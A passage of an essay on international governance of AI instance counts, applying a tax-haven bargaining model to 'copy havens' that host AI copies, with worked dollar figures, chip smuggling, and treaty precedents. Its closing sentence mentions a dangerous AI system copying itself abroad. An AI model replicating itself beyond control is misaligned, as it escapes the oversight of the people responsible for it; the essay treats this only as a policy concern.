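The Montreal Protocol's trade rules disadvantaged countries that stayed outside it, whereas campaigns against tax havens can make the remaining havens richer. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models a government that offers to pay two havens to close. In the model, some investors never send money abroad, some use only one particular haven because of its language or location, and the rest choose the cheapest haven.

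Suppose the government's residents own $100 billion. Of this, $60 billion always stays home, $10 billion would move only to haven A, $5 billion only to haven B, and $25 billion to whichever haven charges less. The home tax is 20% of the money, so neither haven can charge more than that. While both are open, they undercut each other to attract the $25 billion. Elsayyad and Konrad's formulas give A an expected income of $2 billion and B about $1.7 billion. If A closes, B can charge the full 20% on both the $5 billion and the $25 billion, and its income rises to $6 billion.

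A government that closes the havens one at a time therefore pays A $2 billion and then B $6 billion. This $8 billion equals all the extra tax it can collect on the $40 billion that comes home. Its investors also lose access to low fees, so the country is worse off than if it left both havens open. Closing only one is also a mistake, because the other then raises its fees.

The government does better by offering to pay both havens on condition that both accept. Neither can then hope to be the last one open, so A will settle for $2 billion and B for about $1.7 billion, together less than half the cost of paying them one after the other. Each might still refuse if it expected the other to, but a very small payment to a haven that accepted alone would remove that risk. If the government has to pay them one at a time, it should start with the stronger haven. Paying B, the weaker one, first would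 cost about $8.7 billion in total. Elsayyad and Konrad note that the OECD's campaign went from haven to haven and that most of the recent agreements were with smaller ones.

A copy haven could profit in the same way. While several havens compete for hosts, each might charge only one cent an hour per instance, as in the earlier example. The last remaining haven could charge $1 an hour and collect about $88 billion a year from 10 million instances, and its hosts would still make $28 an hour from each. The coalition would then have to offer the haven about a hundred times as much to close, and the haven could afford to pay smugglers high prices for chips.

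The model has only two havens, and no new one can open. If any country with chips and a dependable government could become a copy haven, new havens would soon undercut the last one's $1 price. Hosts would pay less, but the coalition would be worse off because it would have to keep paying countries to stay closed. Elsayyad and Konrad also use payments where a real coalition might use threats. Threats could be more effective against a single remaining haven, since chip makers and banks would have only one country to refuse to serve.

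The last haven could get richer, as a tax haven does, or poorer, as India would have done if it had stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, depending on whether the coalition controls the other havens or their customers. Suppose ten havens sell to customers in ten equal countries. If nine havens close and the customers can still buy wherever they like, the last haven can get ten times as much business. If nine of the customers' countries instead refuse work from havens, the ten havens must compete for a tenth of the market. A coalition should therefore close its own market to havens before it starts closing them, or at the same time. It should also sign up several havens at once, starting with the ones that hosts would be most reluctant to leave. These would probably be well-governed countries with plenty of chips, and may include some of the coalition's friends.

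### Whether anyone can press a large power

The United States best fits this description. If a copy treaty used the Montreal Protocol's rule and took effect only when its members held two-thirds of the world's capacity, the United States could bring it into force alone, and other countries could not do so without it.

A trade ban does less harm to a country that can sell most of its output domestically. In the example with 101 countries, all were the same size. An economy as large as America's would lose a smaller share of its income by staying out, and the others would lose more by refusing to trade with it.

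The best evidence that a large power gives way to such threats comes from a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel imports, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. Barrett reports that President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the United States was already a member of the organisation and did not consider leaving, because membership was worth much more than the steel tariffs. To join a copy treaty, it would have to accept a new rule limiting one of its most important industries.

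Other offers have done worse. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the plan. At Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others matched it, but they didn't, and it settled for 8%. When the United States then refused to ratify, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms. Elsayyad and Konrad's joint offer works because the havens get paid, whereas Europe asked other countries to bear a cost when they could get much of the benefit without it.

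Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, argued that a climate treaty could bring in the United States by restricting trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol and the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste do. But the United States has never ratified the hazardous waste treaty, the Basel Convention, and still trades waste with some members because the treaty allows them to make separate agreements with outsiders. Members of a copy coalition who depended on American cloud companies would be tempted to ask for a similar clause.

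Large powers joined the Montreal Protocol largely because it suited them. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that the expected benefits were big enough for some influential countries to justify acting alone. Protecting elections and welfare budgets might likewise justify a copy cap, but a country can protect its own without other countries joining. A large power would have more reason to want a worldwide cap if it feared a dangerous AI system copying itself abroad. To get that cap, it would probably have to let foreign inspectors count the instances in its own data centres.
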